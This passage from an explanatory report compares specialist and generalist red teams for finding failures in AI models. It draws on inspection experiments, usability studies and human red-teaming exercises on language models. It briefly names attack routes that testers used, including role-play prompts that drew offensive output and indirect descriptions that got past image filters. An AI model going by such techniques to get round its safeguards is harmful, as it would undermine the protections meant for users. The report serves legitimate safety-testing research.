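Some of this loss comes from lower average skill, since each specialist now finds 41 failures alone instead of 50. Deeper skill could make up for it. If the specialists never missed anything in their own areas, each would find 49 failures alone, fewer than the generalist's 50, but the two of them would find 82 together. So whether the shop should prefer specialists depends on how good they are in their areas, which it can test by planting known failures, and on how many failures fall outside those areas, which it has no direct way to learn before the search.

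### An estimate from railway signalling

Littlewood and colleagues applied their formula to an earlier experiment on safety-critical railway software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer-science students, trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it, and asked them to find eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The two groups struggled with different faults. For instance, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed.

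| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |

The mixed pair does best on both programs. On the first, the covariance was slightly positive, so two methods can be worth combining even when they tend to miss the same faults. But these figures are calculated from individual students' miss rates, and nobody observed pairs at work. The comparison changes the method while keeping the number of people constant, and it doesn't include a generalist because the experimenters trained nobody in both methods. A checker with no weak spots, whose chance of missing each fault was the checkers' average of 42.6%, would miss only 18.1% of faults in two searches, slightly fewer than the mixed pair.

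Littlewood and colleagues also present a case in which repeating one method seems to work better than mixing two. They imagine a program in which faults in the labels for train routes, which testers were good at catching, make up half of all faults instead of a quarter. By their estimate, two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, even though the covariance is negative. But they use the average miss rate for each class of fault, which, as they point out, hides the variation within a class and makes repetition look better than it is. If the variation within each class were the same as in the experiment, two testers would miss about 23%, more than the mixed pair.

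### Where the next hour should go

The table of expected finds shows diminishing returns. The investigator's first search finds 50 failures, her second adds 16 and her third adds 8. If the engineer does the second search instead, it adds 34. This suggests a simple rule, which is to give the next hour to whoever is likely to add the most new failures. For a searcher with miss probabilities s(x), that number is:

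expected new failures = the sum over all x of (chance that x is still unfound) × (1 − s(x))

In the version with Polish failures, about 31 failures remain after the investigator and the engineer have each searched once, and 18 of those are in Polish. Ten more hours from the investigator would find about 7 more failures, and ten hours from the generalist about 15. A Polish-speaking tester who misses Polish failures with probability 0.2 and others with probability 0.8 would find about 17, so she should search next. After that, the generalist is the best choice, because no area has many failures left and she has moderate skill in all of them. She would find about 7 more, and each specialist only about 5.

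Littlewood and colleagues prove a related result for campaigns planned entirely in advance. If several methods are interchangeable in overall effectiveness, including when engineers repeat or combine them, the best plan uses all of them as evenly as possible. With three such methods and five searches, a 2–1–2 split is better than 3–1–1. This condition is hard to meet, so they suggest adjusting how much work counts as one search, for example by letting testers run more cases until testing and checking are equally effective.

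The rule of choosing one search at a time can go wrong because each choice ignores later searches. In the version without Polish failures, a generalist who misses each failure with probability 0.45 would find 55 in the first search, more than either specialist. A shop following the rule would therefore pick her first, then pick her again, and find 80 failures in total. The two specialists would have found 84. A shop that knows it can run exactly two searches should therefore compare pairs of searchers, not individuals.

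In practice, the shop doesn't know anyone's miss probabilities. It could give every candidate a short trial and compare how many new failures each adds per hour, or use the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is new. Both methods favour searchers who find many trivial failures quickly.

To correct for that, the shop can weight each failure by how often customers meet it. Littlewood and colleagues show that all their formulas still hold with such weights, but the best team can change. If refund failures account for 90% of customers' encounters with failures, and the shop fixes every failure found, 10% of those encounters remain after two searches by the fraud investigator and 16% after one search by each specialist. The pair still finds more distinct failures, 84 against 66, but the investigator alone makes the agent more reliable.

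All of this assumes that the target model does not change. If its developers retrain it during the search, the probabilities of missing a failure change, and the attackers may do best by choosing randomly among several methods, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

### Do diverse teams beat the ablest people?

So a searcher's value depends on who else has already looked. The economists Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a stronger claim, which people often cite in favour of mixed teams. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either the 20 with the best scores or 20 at random. They give conditions under which the random group is better, and summarise this as "diversity trumps ability".

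Their main evidence is a simulation with 2,000 points in a ring, each given a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 steps, and moves forward by one of its jumps whenever that leads to a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next solver takes over from the same point, and the group stops when none of its members can reach a higher value. With jumps of up to 12 steps, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers had similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

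Hong and Page also prove a theorem. It concerns a problem with one best answer and a pool of solvers that meets these conditions:

- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and running the same solver again from where it stopped changes nothing.
- No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
- Whenever the current answer is not the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
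- One solver is better on average than all the others.

According to the theorem, if solvers are drawn at random from such a pool, with repeats allowed, then for some group sizes a random group is certain to outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger draw.

The mathematician Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem has almost no content. In her example, a pool has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times almost certainly selects all six, who by assumption always reach the best answer together. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 almost certainly selects 50 copies of the best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The extra copies add nothing, so the theorem is comparing the whole pool with one of its members.

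Thompson also found an error in Hong and Page's formal version of the third condition. It requires only that some solver move to a different answer, which might be no better if two answers have the same value. In her counterexample, with four answers and three solvers, the whole pool does no better than its best member. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, proves that under the theorem's conditions a large enough random group will contain the best solver and always agree on the best answer, which hardly resembles a real committee. Romaniega also objects to the theorem's treatment of copies, since a group of identical geniuses could divide up the work. The paper derives an opposite theorem, in which ability trumps diversity, from assumptions that exclude copies.

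The theorem's conditions resemble an extreme case of the shop's problem. Each solver either always or never gets past a given point. This is like a tester whose miss probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a second search by the same tester would find nothing new. The third condition is like assuming that for every failure, the pool contains someone who can find it. That assumption excludes the Polish failures, which are the reason the specialists found fewer failures than the generalist.

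Thompson's criticism of the simulation has held up less well. She reproduced Hong and Page's result but argued that it showed the benefits of randomness, because groups that scored highest on their measure of diversity did worse than the typical random group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, answer that the measure was flawed because it compares jumps position by position. It counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same jumps. When they built groups that covered as many different jumps as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that in nearly half of the random groups, the members together had all twelve jumps. The random groups apparently won through coverage, as did the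 two specialists who beat the generalist when every failure belonged to one of their areas.

Groups of the best performers may have lost to random groups because the simulation left little room for skill. On a ring of random values, a solver that does well is mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues found that success on one such ring did not predict success on the next, so it would be misleading to call the best performers experts. They then smoothed the values so that neighbouring points were similar, which made some jumps useful on ring after ring. With jumps of up to 12 steps, groups of the best performers beat random groups by a small but consistent margin once the randomly set points were more than about four steps apart on average.

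Random groups regained the lead when the solvers had a wider range of jumps, and they usually did better when all the members searched at once and everyone continued from the best point found. The best performers had the advantage when groups were small, and groups that mixed the two types often beat both. Reijula and Kuorikoski built a staircase of rising values into the ring and found a similar trade-off. Groups of the best performers won when groups were small and climbing the staircase took only a few different jumps, while random groups had a slight advantage when groups were large and the climb took many.

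If these models apply to red teams at all, they favour proven attackers when the team has three or four members whose tricks carry over from one AI model to the next, and a more varied mix when the team is large and the target is unfamiliar. No experiment in these papers tests this on people. In workshop comments on Hong and Page's work, the philosopher Mayo-Wilson concludes more modestly that "choose the best individuals" is not true by definition. So the shop shouldn't pick four testers only by how many failures each finds alone.

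Hong and Page's result doesn't support dividing the search into areas, because their solvers have no assigned areas and work in turn on one shared answer. A red team resembles them when its members build on one another's partial successes to create a single strong attack. When the team wants as many distinct failures as possible, the covariance formula is a better guide. The simulation also doesn't give groups equal budgets. Each group continues until it is stuck, and Reijula and Kuorikoski note that groups with more varied jumps search for longer.

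Above all, the simulation has no generalist, because every solver has exactly three jumps. A single solver with all twelve jumps would get stuck only where a group with all twelve between them would, but Hong and Page's rules don't allow such a solver.

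## What do controlled experiments with human inspectors show?

Two specialists can outperform a generalist if they tend to miss different failures, and software engineers have tested whether giving people different assignments has this effect. In their experiments, people of similar skill look for defects in the same document or interface, and the experimenters mainly vary what they tell each person to look for.

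### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

In a software inspection, several people read a document, such as the requirements for a new program, and list its defects before anybody writes code from it. They usually read without guidance or all use the same checklist. Perspective-based reading gives each reader a role and a task. The tester writes tests for every requirement, the designer sketches a design, and the user drafts a manual. If the tester can't work out what result a test should give, they have found a gap in the requirements.

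Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried this with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 others in the main run in 1995. Everyone read two documents in their usual way on a Monday, then learned one role and read two more that Wednesday. Two of the four documents were general requirements documents, for a cash machine (29 planted defects) and a parking garage (27). The other two described NASA flight software and had 15 planted defects each. With or without roles, the developers had up to three hours per document in the pilot and two in the main run.

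The inspectors worked alone. Basili and colleagues later grouped the inspectors' results into every possible trio and counted a defect as found if any member had listed it. Each trio with roles had one user, one designer and one tester.

| Share of defects found | One reader, usual method | One reader with a role | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, one per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general documents | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
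| Pilot, NASA documents | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Main run, general documents | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| Main run, NASA documents | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

In the main run, teams of three with roles found about four more defects in each general document and about one more in each NASA document. Both differences were significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0007 and p = 0.039), but neither difference was significant in the pilot.

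Most of this gain probably comes from the roles making each person a better reader, rather than from dividing the work. On the general documents in the main run, roles raised the trios' score by 29% and individual readers' score by 30%. If readers found defects independently and all defects were equally hard, better individual reading alone would have added about 12 of the trios' 14 percentage points. Different roles also found many of the same defects in the cash-machine document, where the designers together found 11 and readers in other roles found nine of those.

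Even the individual improvement is uncertain. Everyone used a role on the second day, so practice could have helped. Fatigue could also have affected the results. On Monday, people worked without roles and read a NASA document before a general one. On Wednesday, they used roles and read a general document first. If people read worse when they are tired, this schedule would exaggerate the benefit of roles on general documents and hide it on NASA ones, which fits the pattern in the table.

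*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses the original data on individual readers. The kind of document and how early or late in the day people read it predicted how many defects they found, while using a role made no noticeable difference. But the schedule makes it impossible to tell whether readers tired or roles helped only with general documents, because both would produce the same scores.

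Readers also didn't always stick to their assigned roles. Some experienced developers told Basili and colleagues that they had gone back to their normal way of reading. A less experienced one liked having a single role, saying "I get confused trying to wear all the hats". Years of experience in the assigned role had little relation to the number of defects found, so the experiment is evidence about assigning roles rather than about specialist skill.

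### Do different roles find different defects?

In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000), Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested the assumption behind the method directly. They divided 30 master's students at Lund University equally among the three roles and gave each student either the cash-machine or the parking-garage document. The students took between 88 and 306 minutes, with no significant difference between roles. Each found about a quarter of the planted defects, a share similar to that of the NASA developers in the pilot.

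Readers in the three roles did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. In each document, the 15 readers together found 24 defects, ten of which were found by at least one reader in each role.

The published data also allow a comparison between mixed trios and trios whose readers all had the same role. On the parking-garage document, both kinds of trio find 14.3 of the 30 listed defects on average. On the cash-machine document, mixed trios find 14.9 of 29 and same-role trios 14.4, so the benefit of mixing roles is half a defect at most. This comparison isolates the effect of mixing roles better than the NASA experiment does, because every reader has a role and the training that goes with it.

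With only five readers in each role per document, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to show that their test was sensitive enough, but they simulated ten readers per role on a single document, twice as many as they had. Even with ten, the test was sure to detect a difference only when a role's chance of finding its own kind of defect was more than 30 percentage points above its chance of finding the others. If each role really found 40% of its own third of the defects and 20% of the rest, the experiment might well have missed the difference, but a mixed trio's advantage over a same-role trio would still be less than one defect out of 30.

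### Mixed results from other laboratories

Regnell and colleagues also summarise nine earlier studies. Besides the NASA experiment, two compared perspective-based reading with unguided reading, and the results of both favoured roles. In Kaiserslautern, 51 students did better with roles, both individually and in simulated teams, although students in different roles did not differ significantly in the classes of defect they caught. In Maryland, 66 students found more defects with roles but fewer per hour, so an unguided reader with the same total time might have caught up. A study of 48 students in Trondheim compared two versions of the roles, and the more detailed instructions made people take longer without finding more defects.

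The other five studies concern a related method in which each reader looks for one class of defect, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. In the original experiment, with 48 students in Maryland, these readers found about 35% more defects than readers who had a checklist or no guidance. They did better on their assigned class and no worse on the rest, so they evidently kept reporting other defects when they noticed them.

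Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and got the same results. Researchers in Bari and Linköping tested 54 students in total and found no advantage. A group at Strathclyde tested 50 students and found an advantage on only one of two documents.

Hayes combined these five studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that their effects varied too much to be treated as a single effect. The two American studies agreed most closely. Hayes suggested that this may be because the American readers knew the notation better, or because one of the documents described a cruise control, which was more common in American cars than in European ones. If so, a narrow assignment helps mainly people who already understand the system, but Hayes could not test this with the data.

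A later meta-analysis, by Ciolkowski in 2009, covered perspective-based reading. Madeyski and Kitchenham (2015), in *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*, corrected and reanalysed its data, which have 21 entries. Some entries use a checklist as the control and others use unguided reading. A reader with a role may beat an unguided one simply because she had some guidance. A checklist gives the control group guidance too, so it is the better control for testing whether dividing the work helps.

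### What specialist skill adds

Usability researchers have better evidence about skill. In a heuristic evaluation, people independently judge an interface against recognised principles, such as giving clear error messages. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave three groups of people the same printed dialogue from a telephone banking system, in which a customer enters all the details of a $1,000 transfer, confirms it, and only then hears that she cannot use the function. The dialogue had 16 known usability problems. Nobody had planted them, but because the list came partly from the evaluators' own reports, it may omit problems that everyone missed.

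| Evaluators | Average share found by one person | Share found by a group |
|---|---|---|
| 31 computer-science students | 22% | 51% with five people |
| 19 usability specialists | 41% | 74% with three, 87% with five |
| 14 specialists in both usability and telephone systems | 60% | 81% with two, 90% with three |

Two people with both kinds of expertise found more problems than three ordinary usability specialists did. Their advantage came mostly from knowing about telephones. Five of the 16 problems account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups, and all five matter more in a telephone system than on a screen. For example, the menu gave the number to press before saying what it was for, so callers had to remember each number until they knew whether they wanted it. Of the specialists with both kinds of expertise, 71% noticed this problem, compared with 11% of the ordinary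 usability specialists.

The double specialists did about as well as ordinary specialists or better on the other problems, so a team made up entirely of double specialists is hard to improve on. Nielsen's figures for each problem imply, by the covariance formula, that a double specialist and an ordinary specialist would together find about 74% of the problems, compared with about 80% for two double specialists.

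The comparison is only a rough test of skill, because the students differed from the professionals in much more than usability training. It also doesn't test division of labour, because everyone had the same instructions and nobody had expertise in telephones alone. For the online shop, the equivalent of a double specialist would be an experienced red-teamer who also knows how refund fraud works.

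### How many evaluators are enough?

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a curve to results from 11 interfaces, some judged by evaluators and others tested on users:

found(i) = N(1 − (1 − L)^i)

Here i is the number of people, N is the total number of problems in the interface, and L is the chance that one person finds an average problem. L averaged 0.31 over these studies. At that rate, one person finds 31% of the problems, each further person finds 31% of those left, and five people would find 84%. This is the basis of a popular rule that five users are enough.

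The main objection to the rule is that L varies widely, with fitted values from 0.12 to 0.58. Five people would find only 47% of the problems at the lowest value and 99% at the highest. The lowest value came from a test of a suite of office programs, in which 15 users ran into 145 problems. Of these, 76 affected only one user each, a sign that many more remained. A team can estimate L and N from its own early results, but Nielsen and Landauer found that estimates of N were unreliable with two or three people and reasonably stable only with about six or more.

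The curve also treats all problems as equally easy to find. In the banking dialogue, double specialists found 60% of the problems on average, so with L = 0.6 the curve predicts that four of them would find 97%. But only 21% of the double specialists noticed that the error message gave no hint of what the customer should do next, which Nielsen classed as a major problem. Four of them, working independently, would all miss it about 39% of the time. Unequal difficulty makes a search level off before it is complete, and Nielsen and Landauer acknowledge that their model tends to underestimate N, the total number of problems.

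Nielsen and Landauer calculated that 16 evaluators, rather than five, would be worth paying for in a single round of testing on a medium-to-large project. They assumed that each evaluator cost $600 and that finding a problem was worth $15,000. The sixteenth evaluator would find only about 0.05 of a new problem on average, but that is worth about $730, which is more than the evaluator costs. The ratio of benefits to costs was highest at about four evaluators or three users. Using a few people at a time therefore makes sense when designers fix the problems and test again, and Nielsen and Landauer defend their earlier advice to use about five on this basis.

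The curve describes what happens when more people do the same job, so total effort grows with every person added. It can't show whether five specialists would do better than five generalists.

### Assigned roles in usability inspection

Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman made that comparison in *Perspective-based Usability Inspection*, with 24 professionals at a government organisation. Twelve carried out an ordinary heuristic evaluation of two versions of a web form. The other twelve inspected the same forms in three groups of four. One group focused on novice users, another on expert users and the third on error handling. Everyone had up to 100 minutes. Because different people used the two methods, practice with one couldn't improve the results of the other, as it could have at NASA. The forms came from a live project, so their problems occurred naturally.

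Three inspectors with different roles found about 30% more problems than three with the general method. This is the best evidence in these studies that a team with assigned roles can find more problems than a team of the same size without them in the same time. Once again, though, individuals with roles found more problems in total, not just in their own area. Each role came with a step-by-step procedure, while the control group had only a list of principles. The groups also differed slightly, with three cognitive researchers among those with roles and one in the control group.

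Another study suggests that one person can get much of the benefit of focus by taking the roles in turn. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Kurosu and colleagues, who split each inspection into shorter sessions on separate topics, such as ease of operation and the needs of disabled users. Each inspector covered all the topics, but only one per session. Kurosu and colleagues reported more than twice as many problems as with ordinary heuristic evaluation.

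### From documents to AI models

The effect of focus on individual inspectors is the finding most likely to apply to red teaming, and it changes what a fair test requires. If the shop gives its four specialists detailed guidance on refunds, hidden instructions, legal promises and Polish, it should give the generalists the guidance for all four areas. Each generalist could spend two and a half hours on each area. If the specialists still found more, the shop could attribute the difference to the division of work rather than to better guidance.

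The small effect of roles on overlap may not carry over to AI models. All three readers of a requirements document read the same pages, so the tester can hardly avoid seeing a defect that the designer would also catch. A person testing a chatbot sees only the answers to what she types. If she never writes in Polish, she can't come across a Polish failure by accident. Assigned areas should therefore reduce overlap more on a model than on a document, but they should also leave more failures between areas undiscovered. Experiments with assigned red-team tasks on language models can test both predictions.

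A document's defects also stay the same from one reading to the next, and an experimenter who planted 29 of them knows what share a team has found. There is no complete list of the ways a model can fail, so a team can calculate only how much of an existing list it has covered.

Some overlap between testers is also useful because an attack on a model may work only some of the time. If a refund trick works on the shop's agent one time in ten, a tester who tries it once will probably see it fail and move on. If ten testers each try it once, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will expose the flaw. Most of that repetition would be wasted in a document inspection, but a team that eliminates all overlap when testing a model needs each specialist to try promising attacks more than once.

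## What do human red teams on language models show?

None of the main studies of recruited human red teams compares testers who are assigned areas with testers who are free to test anything, given the same hours and the same model. The studies are therefore only a rough test of whether assigning areas reduces overlap and leaves gaps. Their clearest result is about who can tell that a model has failed.

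### A crowd with no assigned areas

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early, large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers got a short list of example topics, but nobody told them where to look or defined what was harmful. At each turn, they saw two replies and picked the worse one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a failure. At the end of the conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

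The workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Ganguli and colleagues used models of three sizes with different safety measures, but gave every worker the same instructions. The exercise therefore shows how a large crowd behaves when left to itself, but not whether organising the workers differently would have found more failures.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful answers. Workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which encouraged them to work fast. A few reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the group and the first letter, so hundreds of their attacks may amount to one failure.

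The crowd also missed some types of attack. The models were trained on code as well as ordinary text, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked for harmful code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found that a model would produce offensive content if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the published attacks contain no examples of this. The staff knew the models well and nobody recorded how long they spent, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of insiders. It does show that adding people with similar backgrounds and the same instructions can leave whole types of failure undiscovered.

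Ganguli and colleagues kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. They suspect that experts in more fields would have thought to test code, and that a hint in the instructions might have been enough. But a fixed list of areas would have had gaps too. When reviewers sorted 1,000 of the attacks into 20 topics, they often had to use "Other". Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with some testers working through a list and others exploring freely.

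Red teaming has changed a lot since 2022. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, and people did the attacking in only 38 of them. Some exercises now last two weeks, and some targets are agents already in use. Ahmad and colleagues expected in 2024 that testers would need more effort to break newer models and more knowledge to judge their answers. The crowd's success rate in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how a similar crowd would do today, though newer models would not make a crowd's effort more even or its backgrounds more varied.

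### A new area for every conversation

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, replaced the open brief with a different assignment for each conversation. In January 2024, their 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Before each one, a program filled in a template with randomly chosen values:

- a rule from the developer's safety policy that the tester should get the model to break
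- how hard to push, at one of three levels
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

The tester then chose a topic herself. For the online shop, a similar program might assign a tester to push gently for a refund without a return while pretending to ask about delivery times.

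STAR's testers don't become specialists, because each tester's area changes with every conversation. STAR therefore tests the effect of assigning areas to testers without special skill or long practice in any one area. It resembles the usability method in which each inspector takes the topics in turn.

To see how the assignments affected coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with Anthropic's from 2022 and those from the 2023 DEF CON contest, both of which were collected under more open instructions. They also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used embeddings to sort them into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. The table combines those clusters into broader themes.

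| Theme | STAR | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON contest | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender bias, hate | 51% | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Crime, drugs, explosives | 7% | 45% | 9% | 4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | under 1% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Everyday advice, software, images | 1% | 1% | 1% | 44% |
| Everything else | 25% | 32% | 54% | 39% |

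The testers mostly followed their instructions about what to attack. Half of the STAR conversations are about bias or hate, the two subjects Weidinger and colleagues chose to study most closely. Within those subjects, the attacks covered the demographic groups fairly evenly, except for a few groups from which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

But the search as a whole was no broader. The Gini-Simpson index, here the chance that two randomly drawn conversations belong to different clusters, is 0.86 for STAR, 0.88 for Anthropic's crowd and 0.90 for DEF CON. Weidinger and colleagues similarly conclude that open instructions don't produce broader coverage than detailed ones. A team therefore loses nothing by choosing its targets deliberately, provided it chooses the right ones. The STAR testers had almost no conversations about passwords or personal data, which fits the prediction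 that testers will barely explore areas nobody assigns.

All three groups of testers largely missed what users complained about. Everyday advice, software and images account for 44% of the flagged conversations but only about 1% of each group's conversations. Part of this gap exists because the STAR testers, unlike real users, couldn't upload files. The embeddings may also have picked up differences in style between models. Even so, a gap this large suggests that testers who set out to break a model, with or without assigned areas, spend little time on the ordinary requests where users run into trouble.

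The comparison matches the number of conversations but not the effort. STAR's testers spent 1,614 hours attacking, about 12 minutes per conversation, while Anthropic's workers could average six minutes or less. The groups also attacked different models in different years. The clusters include every attempt, whether or not it worked, so they measure what people tried, not how many distinct failures they found. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment.

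STAR's random combinations also help to find failures that lie between areas. No single race or gender stood out as a more likely target of the model's hate speech or stereotypes, but the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. If one tester had covered race and another gender, each might have reported nothing unusual. This is a reason for the shop to combine its areas, so that somebody is assigned to try refunds in Polish. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and each one needs enough conversations to give a reliable result, so Weidinger and colleagues limited themselves to certain pairs of race and gender. They also warn that experts may find it harder to use their knowledge under such detailed instructions, and suggest offering them the instructions as starting points.

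The wording of a brief may matter as well as the area it names. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker five briefs adapted from ones that organisations, including Anthropic, had written for human testers. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief contained examples of the behaviour to look for, and 14.4% when it didn't. They succeeded less often when the brief included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when it didn't (18.7%). With only five briefs, some other difference between them could explain these gaps, and a definition that makes an AI attacker refuse might help a human tester. Even so, a fair test should give both teams the same examples and definitions.

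### Eliciting a failure and recognising one

To report a failure, a tester has to get the model to fail and notice that it has. STAR is unusually informative because Weidinger and colleagues tested whether belonging to the group an attack targeted helped testers with either step.

Belonging to the targeted demographic group made no clear difference to how well people attacked the model. The researchers gave half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders. Members got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time and outsiders 29%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members had been expected to know the stereotypes about their own group better, and perhaps they did, but it didn't make them more successful.

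For judging the results, it did matter. Members of the targeted group decided that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, and outsiders in about 40%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which is not a significant difference. (For the two rules together, the paper's text gives 45% for members and 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38–39% for outsiders, which fits the separate figures much better.)

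Members and outsiders also objected to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. So a panel of only outsiders would miss some failures, and a panel of members might miss others. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to judge it, but there is no answer key to settle which judgements are correct.

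Even people with no particular expertise often disagree about whether an attack worked, so the number of failures counted in a red-teaming exercise depends heavily on who rates the conversations. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale the attackers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the full scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised the second figure to 0.55.

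The two skills combine by multiplication:

chance of reporting a failure = chance of eliciting it × chance of recognising it

Suppose the shop's agent can make 100 different false statements about customers' legal rights. A security engineer is good at getting it to talk but knows little law. A consumer lawyer knows the law but has little skill at getting the agent to talk.

| Who attacks | Who reads the answers | Elicited | Share recognised | Reported |
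|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Engineer | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Lawyer | Lawyer | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Engineer | Lawyer | 50 | 90% | 45 |

The lawyer reports nearly three times as many failures as the engineer, so she looks like the better red teamer, but she is worse at making the agent fail. The best arrangement is for the engineer to attack and the lawyer to read the conversations. Reading takes less time than attacking. In STAR, at least two people read each conversation, for a total of 1,622 hours, so one reading took under six minutes, about half as long as the conversation itself. If the engineer attacks for ten hours and the lawyer reads for five, they report 45 failures in 15 hours. The lawyer working alone for 15 hours would report about 40, assuming she kept finding failures at the same rate.

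The formula is too simple in one respect, because recognizing an error also guides the attack. When the agent gives a slightly wrong answer, the lawyer will press it on that point, while the engineer may move on without noticing. A lawyer who reads the transcript a week later can report the small error but can't find out what pressing the agent would have revealed. Having her sit beside the engineer would solve this, but it would mean paying both of them for every hour.

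Red teamers also have to recognize false alarms. Some of Anthropic's workers tried to get personal information out of the models and apparently succeeded, but Ganguli and colleagues found that some of the addresses weren't real. Answers about bombs and drugs were harder to check. The researchers didn't know enough about weapons or chemistry to tell how dangerous an answer was, and they didn't know whether the workers could tell.

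### How laboratories choose and use experts

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI decides which experts to recruit. Staff first identify areas where a new model may be more capable, where earlier models broke OpenAI's policies, or where people are likely to use the new model. For each area, they write questions or hypotheses about who could cause harm, and to whom. Then they look for people with suitable backgrounds, who can narrow or broaden the areas as they learn more. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company had outsiders test its o1 models' resistance to jailbreaks, handling of requests for help in planning attacks, uses in the natural sciences, and ability to do AI research.

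This process produced findings that OpenAI took seriously. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Testers of the company's DALL-E image generators found that they could get sexual images by describing similar-looking things instead. Scientists assessed how well the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments.

These examples call for very different amounts of expertise. Few people can tell whether a biological protocol would work, but anyone can notice a chatbot speaking in the user's voice, so additional generalist testers might also have found that failure. Ahmad and colleagues don't say what generalists would have found in the same hours, so their account is good evidence that outside testers find problems worth fixing, but much weaker evidence that specialist knowledge was the reason.

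Assigning testers to different areas also makes the comparison harder. If only chemists are told to test chemistry, all the chemistry failures found will come from chemists, however good or bad they are at finding them. Differences in access can have a similar effect. OpenAI lets some testers use early versions without safeguards and others the finished product. A group with the early version will find a larger number of dangerous answers even if its members have no special skill.

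In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that Microsoft's AI red team uses experts largely to recognise failures. The team lets language models judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but finds them less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, it asked specialists to assess answers that neither its own members nor a language model could judge. The paper doesn't report how often the specialists disagreed with the team's members or the models, which would help in deciding how many specialists to hire.

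Experts can also pass on some of their knowledge to general testers. When Microsoft's team tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative or is thinking of self-harm, it worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on written guidelines. These describe realistic situations, give examples of acceptable and risky answers, and rank the possible harm to the user. If such guidelines work, a general tester can recognise many of the failures that a psychologist would, so one psychologist's knowledge can be used in more tests. This would match software inspection, where much of the benefit of a role seems to come from its guidance. But Bullwinkel and colleagues were still developing the guidelines and give no results.

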